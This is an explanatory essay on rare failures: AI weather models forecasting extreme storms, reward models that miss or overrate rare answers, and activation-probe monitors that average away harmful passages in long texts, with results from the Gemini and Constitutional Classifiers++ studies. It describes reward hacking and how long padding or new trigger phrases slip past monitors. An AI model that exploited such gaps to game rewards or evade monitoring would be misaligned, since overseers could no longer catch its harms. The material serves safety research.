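*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The storm brought about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city. The most in GraphCast's training data for that area was 33 mm, yet it forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. The researchers then trained it further on data in which similar storms elsewhere never exceeded 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, while its global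 accuracy barely changed. The original model had apparently applied what it learned from heavy rain in other regions to Dubai.

FuXi's training data included equally heavy storms, but it forecast only about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead. One day ahead it forecast 44 mm, so a lack of data can't be the main problem. Sun and colleagues attribute the low forecast to smoothing, caused partly by spectral bias and partly by training on squared error several days ahead. Suppose 60 mm of rain will fall in one of ten equally likely places. A forecast that puts all 60 mm in one place has an expected total squared error of 6,480, because it is usually wrong both where it predicts rain and where the rain falls. Forecasting no rain anywhere reduces the error to 3,600, and spreading 6 mm over all ten places halves it to 3,240.

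A better loss can't restore information that the training data lacks. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, the design behind WeatherNext2, on tropical cyclones. FGN is trained on the CRPS, a proper score. For about 90% of the 41 storms they compared from 2025, it predicted the location better than the physics-based ensemble did, but it still underestimated peak winds. ERA5, its main training data, also understates these winds, because its grid cells are about 28 km wide and average out the strongest gusts.

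Google DeepMind and its collaborators addressed this by adding a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the global weather data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then forecast storm intensity more accurately than a specialised US hurricane model. A small amount of the right data can evidently make a large difference if developers know what is missing.

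The model is also fast enough to produce 1,000 ensemble members instead of the usual 50. If an outcome has a 1% chance of occurring in each independent member, the probability that it appears in none of them is about 61% with 50 members and about 0.004% with 1,000.

### How far the lesson carries

Training any system that outputs one number on squared error pushes its prediction towards the conditional mean, which is the average outcome for a given input. Suppose a monitor predicts a conversation's harm on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation with a 1% chance of scoring 100, and otherwise 0, gets a prediction of 1, the same as a trivially rude conversation that is certain to score 1. Developers could separate the two by training the monitor to predict the probability that harm exceeds 90.

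Language models mostly avoid this problem because they output probabilities instead of an average and train on a logarithmic score, which is also proper. But a tester who always takes the model's most likely next token may never see a reply that the model gives 1% of the time.

The results on missing data are less encouraging for AI oversight. GraphCast could learn from storms elsewhere because Dubai's storm followed the same physics. But a trigger phrase can be arbitrary, so a monitor trained on a thousand other triggers may have learned nothing that helps it detect a new one.

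A one-in-a-million failure is about 900 times rarer than the heat records of 2020, and estimates of such small probabilities are harder to score.

Weather forecasters can also count both misses and false alarms, because thermometers record the temperature whether or not anyone predicted a heatwave. Developers of monitors usually lack such a complete record. If people read only the conversations a monitor flags, they will find its false alarms but not its misses. A monitor that flags almost nothing can then look extremely accurate, which is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse.

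## Which dangers can a reward model fail to register?

Because a reward model reduces each answer to a single number, a danger that doesn't change the number has no effect on the language model's training. Sometimes the reward model gives a dangerous answer the same score as a safe one. In other cases it scores both correctly, but the dangerous answer's low score barely changes the training objective, which averages over many answers.

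### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that judges preferred. The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that developers typically build a reward model by replacing the token-prediction layer of a pretrained language model with a linear layer that outputs one number, the reward. The loss for each pair of answers is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred answer's reward minus the other's, and σ(gap) is the predicted probability that the preferred answer is chosen. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Adding 10 to every reward would not change the loss, because it depends only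 on the gaps.

Preference labels record which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose every judge prefers a polite answer to a rude one and a safe recipe to a poisonous one. Both pairs get the same kind of label, so the loss widens the gap between the two reward scores in the same way for each pair. Unless developers also collect ratings of how strong each preference is, the size of the gap reflects how consistently judges agree, not how much harm the worse answer could do.

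### A flaw in one comparison in 10,000

Suppose a reward model prefers the dangerous answer whenever a particular flaw is present, and the flaw appears in one comparison in 10,000. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best reward models agree with the labels on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, 94% of the time. Correcting this error would raise such a score by 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to notice. About 95% of tests with 512 comparisons wouldn't include the flaw.

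A danger that occurs in one of every 10,000 pairs would appear about eight times in a training set of 80,000. Networks can learn exceptions from very few examples, so eight might be enough, but you couldn't tell from the accuracy score whether the reward model had learned this one.

A flaw that is rare in the comparisons can become much more common once developers select answers by reward. In best-of-n sampling, a language model produces n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. If one answer in 10,000 has the flaw and the reward model scores flawed answers above all others, the system will return a flawed answer about 1% of the time with n = 100 and 9.5% with n = 1,000. Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, argues that reward hacking is fundamentally this kind of problem, in which training steers the language model towards rare cases where the reward model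 is unreliable. The paper contains no experiments, so this is still a hypothesis.

### Answers that look alike inside the network

Before the final layer, the network has turned the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, h, called a representation. The linear layer computes the reward as r = w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Subtracting one reward from another gives

r(A) − r(B) = w·(h(A) − h(B))

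so the gap can't exceed ‖w‖ × ‖h(A) − h(B)‖, the length of w times the distance between the two representations. If w has length 10 and the representations are 0.05 apart, the gap is at most 0.5. The reward model can then give the better answer at most a 62% chance of being preferred, even if the other contains a fatal error. A 99% chance would need a gap of 4.6 and so a distance of at least 0.46. This is a smoothness prior built into the architecture. (It also applies to a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations.)

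Training can get around the limit by moving the representations apart or making w longer. But Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the Bradley-Terry loss pushes least on the pairs that most need separating. The size of the update that one pair makes to w is exactly

(1 − σ(gap)) × ‖h(A) − h(B)‖

If a reward model misranks two pairs of answers equally badly, but its representations of the answers are 100 times closer together in one pair, that pair's update to the final layer is 100 times weaker. Xie and colleagues derive a similar upper bound for the rest of the network, assuming that similar representations respond similarly to parameter changes.

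They then measured both quantities on RewardBench. Reasoning pairs, such as a correct program and one with a logical error, were closest together and produced the weakest updates. Safety pairs, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, were much further apart. A reward model may therefore learn to penalise blatant dangers well before subtle ones. A program with a security hole and its corrected version are probably more like the reasoning pairs, although the team didn't test this.

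Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's contribution to training by the distance between the representations of its two answers, relative to a running average. In tests with base models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, it improved results on the reasoning category by over 5% in some cases. This is good evidence that distance had been limiting the models' performance. However, NormBT depends on careful labels, because it also gives more weight to pairs of near-identical answers where the judges' choice was arbitrary.

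### A penalty is not a prohibition

Even if a reward model detects every violation, a finite penalty doesn't make a rule absolute, because developers train the language model to maximise its expected reward. If the penalty is 100 and one answer in 1,000 contains a violation, the violations lower the expected reward by 0.1. Any change that causes these violations still raises the expected reward overall if it adds more than 0.1 in other ways.

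A larger penalty lowers the violation rate at which the penalty cancels out the gain, but not to zero. With a penalty of a million, a gain of 0.1 per answer still offsets one violation in ten million answers, which would be 100 a day in a system that gives a billion answers daily.

Expected utility theory explains why no finite number is large enough. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that the expected value of a single number can represent someone's preferences between gambles if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms. One of these, continuity, requires that if outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes this as the existence of a break-even point.

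*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a short proof that a single-number reward cannot represent an absolute prohibition, under which any chance of a forbidden outcome makes an option worse than every safe one. Suppose p and q are both safe and p is better. Adding even a tiny chance of the forbidden outcome to p makes it worse than q. No probability of that outcome makes the two options equally good, so the preferences violate continuity, which a single-number reward requires.

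Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences without continuity can still be represented by a list of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. When only one outcome is forbidden, Shakerinava and colleagues need just two numbers, the probability of avoiding it and the expected reward. The expected reward then matters only when options are equally likely to avoid that outcome.

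Two real options are almost never exactly equally safe. A language model gives nearly every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so a strict ordering that puts safety first would let minute differences in risk override any amount of usefulness. Most people accept a very small risk of a terrible outcome whenever they drive, and a finite penalty for harm may express that attitude well, but its size is hard to choose. A reward model trained only on Bradley-Terry comparisons is a poor guide, because the gaps between its scores measure how much judges agree rather than how severe the harm is.

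### Limiting the worst answers instead of the average

Training a language model on a reward learned from human judgements is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In a version called Safe RLHF, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes, developers train a separate cost model to measure harm and then solve

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

The algorithm subtracts λ × (cost − d) from the reward and adjusts λ during training, so developers choose the cost limit d instead of a penalty. But the limit applies to average cost, and a model that causes a harm of 100 once in 1,000 answers has the same average cost as one that causes a harm of 0.1 in every answer.

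Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates these two models by averaging over only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 1% of answers, the first model has an average harm of 10 and the second still has 0.1, so a limit of 1 would rule out only the first. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of RLHF that optimises CVaR. CVaR can still miss harms that are much rarer than the chosen fraction. If the harm of 100 happened once in a million answers, the average over the worst 1% would be only 0.01. Averaging over the worst millionth would reveal this harm, but developers would need millions of sampled answers to estimate that average.

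*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's costs, which are scores for harmfulness, with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any quantile, so its median answer, its worst 1% and every other point in the ranking would be at least as safe. Models trained with this method gave less harmful answers than those trained with ordinary Safe RLHF, including on a benchmark unlike the training data, and were about as helpful. However, the method's constraint adds up the reductions in cost across quantiles and ignores the increases, so a large improvement in ordinary answers could satisfy it even if the rarest answers became worse. Developers can give the upper quantiles more weight, but the method estimates these from sampled answers and depends on the cost model giving harmful answers a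 high score.

### When a rare error pays too well

So far the concern has been dangers that cost too little. A reward model can also give a bad answer far too high a reward. To limit this, developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from the original one, by maximising

E[U] − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

Here U is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(P/Q) over the new model's answers, where P is the probability that the new model gives an answer and Q is the probability that the original model gives the same answer.

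Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail completely if rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In that case, for any average reward and any limit on KL divergence above zero, some model reaches that reward while staying within that limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

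The proof raises the chance of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, which increases the average reward by at least about c. The KL divergence is then at most about (c/t) × log(1/q), where q is the original chance of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. The table shows an example with c = 10 and q = 1/t³, and includes the Rényi divergence, an alternative to KL.

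| Threshold t | Original chance of exceeding t | New chance | Rise in average reward | KL divergence | Rényi divergence (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

In the bottom row, the new model behaves like the original in 99,999 answers out of 100,000, and the remaining answer earns a very large reward. The change is so rare that the KL penalty is almost zero. With a light tail, where q = e⁻ᵗ, the same change would raise the average reward by about 10 and add about 10 units of KL at either threshold.

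Kwa and colleagues write the reward U as V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. If V is light-tailed, a model with almost no KL divergence from the original has almost the same average true value, so nearly all of the extra reward is error. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit.

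The reward models the team measured looked light-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha. Both sets of rewards were roughly bell-shaped, though Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. Samples of this size provide little information about rewards that occur once in a million answers, so the team also searched for high-reward sequences directly. Giving the best sequence they found as 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 units and the average reward by less than 0.03.

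This makes catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for those two models, but they are small by current standards and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Light-tailed errors also don't guarantee safety. Suppose V follows a standard bell curve, and the reward model's errors occur only when V is between −1 and 1 and have a variance of 4. Selecting for ever higher U then brings the average true value back to 0, because the highest scores come from mediocre answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues think that this general kind of dependence between errors and true value explains why earlier experiments found that too much optimisation reduced true quality.

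A bounded reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it also limits the penalty for a real catastrophe. If developers clip rewards to between −1 and 1, a violation in one of every 1,000 answers can lower the average reward by at most 0.002.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence

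D_α = log(E[(P/Q)^α]) / (α − 1)

where the average is over the original model's answers and α is greater than 1. As α approaches 1, this becomes KL. A higher α penalises large increases in probability more heavily, which is why the last column of the table goes up while the KL column goes down.

Their theorem covers rewards whose chance of lying at least x from the average is no more than 2exp(−(x/K)^θ), where K sets the scale and a θ below 1 allows heavy tails. The rise in average reward is then at most

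C × (2^(1/θ) × (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2)

where C measures the spread of the rewards and c depends only on α and θ. The bound is finite but loose, since it is at least 2C even if the model hasn't changed. It also doesn't cover tails as heavy as the 1/t³ example, though a limit on the order-2 divergence is enough to bound the gain for any reward with finite variance.

The two penalties also lead to different models. Training with the KL penalty multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ depends on the strength of the penalty. With the order-2 Rényi divergence, the factor is proportional to how far r exceeds a cut-off. If λ is 10 and the cut-off is 0, increasing a reward from 10 to 100 multiplies the factor by about 8,100 under KL but by 10 under Rényi.

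In experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the inflation of extreme rewards and kept the reward model's scores closer to a more trusted measure. For some of these tests, Zhang and colleagues had to artificially make the rewards heavy-tailed, because common open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also tested attacks that searched for tokens with falsely high rewards. Rényi penalties make overrated answers harder to exploit, but they don't help if a dangerous answer has an unremarkable reward.

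Being cautious about high rewards can also mean missing good answers, because a rare high reward is sometimes deserved. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of the reward distribution for each prompt and uses it to choose how strongly to favour the top-scoring answers. This method outperformed fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences.

### Reward models can be too sensitive

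Viswanathan and colleagues found that reward models often give very different rewards to equally good answers, whereas too much smoothness would lead to similar rewards for answers of different quality. When scoring answers to a question that asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, the reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles there that year. Jack Sock, who didn't win one, got −18.8.

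Researchers tested four popular reward models on prompts with several equally good answers, and counted two rewards as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread of rewards for that prompt. The models ranked a better answer above a worse one 93–99% of the time but treated equally good answers as equal only 35–45% of the time. Ordinary accuracy scores mostly measure whether a model ranks better answers above worse ones, so they don't reveal this oversensitivity.

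Language models can learn from these spurious differences. In one experiment, 80% of the reward model's training pairs favoured following instructions correctly, and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained with this reward model first got better at the task, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that edits which preserve an answer's meaning can reverse a reward model's preference. Such edits include paraphrasing and adding a sentence that calls a wrong answer helpful and safe.

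This is consistent with the limit on similar representations, which applies only to answers that are close together in the network. Equally good answers may be far apart, because the network's representation may not match what people care about. A reward model's score can therefore change a lot when a name or the tone changes, and barely change when a small error makes a program unsafe.

Viswanathan and colleagues reduce oversensitivity by grouping answers with similar rewards and giving each group a single score. Across 24 comparisons, training on the grouped rewards was clearly better in ten and never significantly worse. But grouping can erase small, real differences. With grouping, one reward model, GRM, treated equally good answers as equal 79% of the time, up from 41%, but ranked better answers higher 83% of the time, down from 97%. If a subtle danger lowers the reward only slightly,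 grouping could remove that small warning.

Reward hacking can also be more common in cases close to a decision boundary. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. With a reward that checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal, a 2-billion-parameter model's hacking rate was 42.6% on clear examples and 48.1% on ambiguous ones. A reward that also checked for keywords from a reference answer cut these rates to 25.5% and 30.6%.

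Ambiguity made hacking more common, but most of it also occurred on clear examples. The rewards in these tests were written rules instead of learned reward models, and another AI model judged what counted as hacking. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a crude reward fails more often near a boundary, and weaker evidence that smoothness causes the failure.

### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

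Developers can look for a reward model's errors before training exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces a method called REFORM, which starts with a language model that normally gives good answers. At each step, the method takes the most likely next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good answer with an undeservedly low reward. To find bad answers with high rewards, the method uses a language model trained on flipped preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward.

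REFORM applies this search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, keeps the new answers that the reward model misranks, and retrains the reward model with them. Pathmanathan and Huang tested it on two safety datasets by lengthening, capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful text. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less in the retrained models than in ordinary reward models. Accuracy on unaltered answers stayed about the same.

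This helps protect against superficial disguises, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar dangers. The search starts from the pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently, which are unlikely to include a rare danger it misses. It also assumes that a normally good language model keeps writing good answers while the search pushes it towards low rewards. If one of those answers contained a subtle security hole, retraining would teach the reward model to prefer that answer. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest adding human labels, which would help if the labellers could spot the hole.

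*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a language model to find answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. This can expose an error in the first reward model, but not an error that both reward models share.

### When several reward models share the same error

Averaging the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, has the same weakness. If each of m models has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average has an error variance of

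s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Independent errors average out as the number of models, m, grows. But if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging infinitely many models is only as good as averaging two with independent errors.

Shared errors matter even more for rare dangers. Suppose each of five reward models misses 1% of dangerous answers. If the misses are independent, all five will miss one in ten billion dangerous answers. If half of each model's misses come from a blind spot shared by all five, they will all miss about one in 200.

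The reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors when developers build them all from one base model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble reduces reward hacking if its members are unbiased, but warns that models fine-tuned from the same base can all move towards the same flawed preferences. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared ensembles whose members had different random starting points in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because averaging didn't remove errors that were similar across members. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles help most when their members already differ before fine-tuning. The weakest form of ensemble is a single reward model run several times with some of its units randomly switched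 off. Viswanathan and colleagues tried this with four runs per answer and found no improvement over a single score.

Developers can't determine whether a group of reward models will all fail together just by measuring how correlated the failures of each pair are. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a proof of this. Suppose three reward models each fail on half of a set of difficult cases. In one arrangement, all three models succeed on a quarter of the cases, and each of the three possible pairs fails together on a different quarter, so the three never all fail on the same case. In another, all three fail on a quarter of the cases, and each model fails alone on a different quarter. Every pair has a correlation of zero in both arrangements. To tell the arrangements apart, developers need cases where they already know the right answer, and they won't have any for a danger that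 nobody has anticipated.

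## How can a monitor average away the event it should catch?

Monitors often have to reduce a very long text to a single number. A typical monitor scores each token, pools the scores and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Every pooling method rests on an assumption about how harm is spread over a text. If that assumption is wrong, the monitor can miss an attack even when some token scores clearly show one.

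### How a probe scores each token

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, works like the final layer of a reward model and gives a token the score

s = w·x + b

where x is the list of activations and training sets w and b. A higher score means that the probe considers the text more dangerous. Developers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a way to study what each layer of a network represents.

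Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the language model computes anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. But a probe is tied to the model it was trained on. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that fine-tuning the model often makes an unchanged probe much less accurate.

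Reading only one token, such as the last, avoids pooling but works poorly. Last-token probes performed consistently badly in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). In *Latent Undertow* (2026), common typing errors cut a single-position probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points at a 1% false alarm rate. Combining several positions reduced the loss to at most half a point for an error in one place, but errors spread through the text still lowered detection by about 3.8 points.

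### Five ways to pool the scores

Suppose a text has n tokens with scores s₁, …, sₙ. Common ways to pool them include:

- Mean pooling, which takes the average, (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n.
- Attention pooling, which takes a weighted average, Σ exp(aⱼ)sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ). The probe learns to compute each token's attention score aⱼ from its activations.
- Moving-average pooling, which updates an average at every token, mⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)mⱼ₋₁, and takes the highest value it reaches. With α = 0.5, the current token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on.
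- Maximum pooling, which takes the highest sⱼ.
- Rolling-window pooling, which averages the scores in every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

A probe might score harmless tokens −2 and dangerous ones +8, with an alarm threshold of 0. If a fraction f of the tokens is dangerous, the mean is −2 + 10f, so mean pooling raises an alarm only when more than 20% of the tokens are dangerous. A passage of 50 dangerous tokens gives a mean of +0.5 in a text of 200 tokens, but −1.995 in a text of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

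Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the passage raises the long text's mean score by only 0.005, and the mean scores of harmless texts surely differ by far more than that. A cybersecurity textbook, for example, probably has a higher mean score than a cookery book.

Attention pooling delays the problem. Suppose the probe gives dangerous tokens an attention score 5 higher than harmless ones, so that each counts about 148 times as much. The 50 dangerous tokens then get 98% of the weight in the short text but 7% in the long one, and the pooled score falls from 7.8 to −1.3. The score drops below zero at about 30,000 tokens.

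Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that some dilution is unavoidable. If all attention scores in a text of n tokens lie within a fixed range of width δ, no token can get more than exp(δ)/n of the total weight, and this limit shrinks to zero as the text grows. They also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. As the sets grew beyond that size, the network spread its attention over more items. The proof concerns attention inside transformers, but an attention probe computes its weights with the same formula.

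The larger the range δ, the longer the input must be before dilution matters. When Gemma 2B, a small language model, processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens, δ averaged 5.7 across its attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights). With that range, one token among 100,000 could get at most 0.3% of the weight. In Gemma 7B, the widest range was 32.7, large enough that the limit has no effect at any practical length.

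Maximum pooling doesn't dilute a high score, but it raises more false alarms as texts get longer. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score in a harmless text would then average about 0.7 for 200 tokens and 2.4 for 100,000. With an alarm threshold of 2, the monitor would flag 0.6% of the short harmless texts and 96% of the long ones. Raising the threshold to 3.2 would cut the rate for long texts to about 1%, but the monitor would then miss weaker signs of danger.

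The table shows the pooled score for each method. The last column includes the random variation, and the others leave it out.

| Pooling | 50 dangerous tokens together in 200 | 50 together in 100,000 | 50 far apart in 100,000 | Harmless text of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | −1.995 | −1.995 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 7.8 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Moving average (α = 0.5) | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0.5 |
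| Maximum | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Rolling window of ten | 8 | 8 | −1 | −0.6 |

With the threshold at 0, only the rolling window catches the passage in the long text without also flagging the harmless text. It misses dangerous tokens that are far apart, because more than 20% of the tokens in a window must still be dangerous, which means at least three of the ten.

Maximum pooling with a threshold of 5 would classify every column correctly, but only because +8 is so far above the noise. If dangerous tokens scored 0 on average, with the same random variation, the highest of the 50 would typically be about 2.2, which is lower than the highest harmless score in the long text. A rolling window would still average about 0 inside the passage, clearly above −0.6.

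### What happened with Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error at Google DeepMind. The team wanted a probe that could use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. The test set included prompts the team had lengthened with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

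For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They used the same data to set the alarm threshold, and weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The validation data contained no long prompts, so the thresholds suited short texts.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
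|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Maximum-pooled probe with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

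The probes performed fairly similarly on short attacks, so testing only short prompts would have given little warning of the failures on long ones. Developers can check for this problem by placing the same dangerous passage in longer and longer harmless texts.

The maximum-pooled probe with 20 heads adds up the highest score from each of 20 sets of learned weights. Each of these scores tends to be higher for longer prompts, which probably explains why the probe flagged so many harmless ones.

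Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window attention probe for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest of these averages. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which this probe would have missed seven and the mean-pooled probe 229. With only seven misses, the rolling-window probe's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%, but it is clearly far below the mean-pooled probe's.

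The miss rate also depends on how much developers care about false alarms. When the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, the rolling-window probe missed 9.96% of the long attacks but flagged only 0.37% of the harmless long prompts.

Attention pooling worked well once the training data included long prompts, so the blind spot came from combining attention pooling with short training texts. The probe may have learned to separate its attention scores more widely, though the team didn't report measuring this. But training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the AI chips' memory. A better pooling method achieved similar results with only short training texts.

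The researchers also searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search arrived at a form of maximum pooling by itself. The best design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. Because the search used some long prompts to compare designs, this is weaker evidence that a design found with short texts will work on long ones.

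How well the repair works also depends on the length of the attack. The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns, perhaps because no short window looked dangerous enough. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41% of these attacks but flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

Averaging across a whole text sometimes works better than focusing on its most suspicious part. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as those about medical problems, from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. Mean and attention pooling generally beat maximum and rolling-window pooling. The researchers suggest this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole text. Maximum pooling came close on one set of medical records, where particular words may have been enough to identify high stakes. Kramár and colleagues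 likewise found that ordinary attention pooling was among the best methods on 12 public datasets where the training and test texts were similar.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses a cheap monitor on every case and an expensive one on a small share of them. In the Gemini study, the probe dismissed prompts that scored below one threshold and flagged those that scored above another. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the rest. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language model on every prompt. The best cascade made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. The share of prompts it sent to the language model is given as 8% in one part of the paper and about 3% in another.

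Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* system is a cascade for detecting requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic, which did not affect users, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores:

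final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The monitor would have refused 0.05% of queries, using about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier design that ran one large classifier on everything. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the monitor and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

Combining the probe's score with a separate classifier's helps because the two monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This is an advantage over combining reward models built from the same base, which are likely to share errors.

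But a cascade can't correct an attack that the first stage confidently dismisses. If the first stage dismisses a share m₁ of attacks, and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the system misses

m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

With m₁ at 88%, even a perfect second stage would leave 88% of attacks undetected. Dilution is especially harmful here because it makes a dangerous text look safe rather than uncertain. A mean-pooled probe that scores the long text in the earlier example at −1.995 would probably not send it to the second stage. In the Anthropic trial, the probe was the only monitor to examine about 94.5% of the traffic.

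### What the training labels assume

Pooling also affects training, because developers usually label whole conversations as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score each token as it arrives. Suppose two conversations have the same harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. If the loss compares every token's score with the whole conversation's label, the opening counts as harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other, so training pushes the probe towards giving the opening a 50% probability of being harmful.

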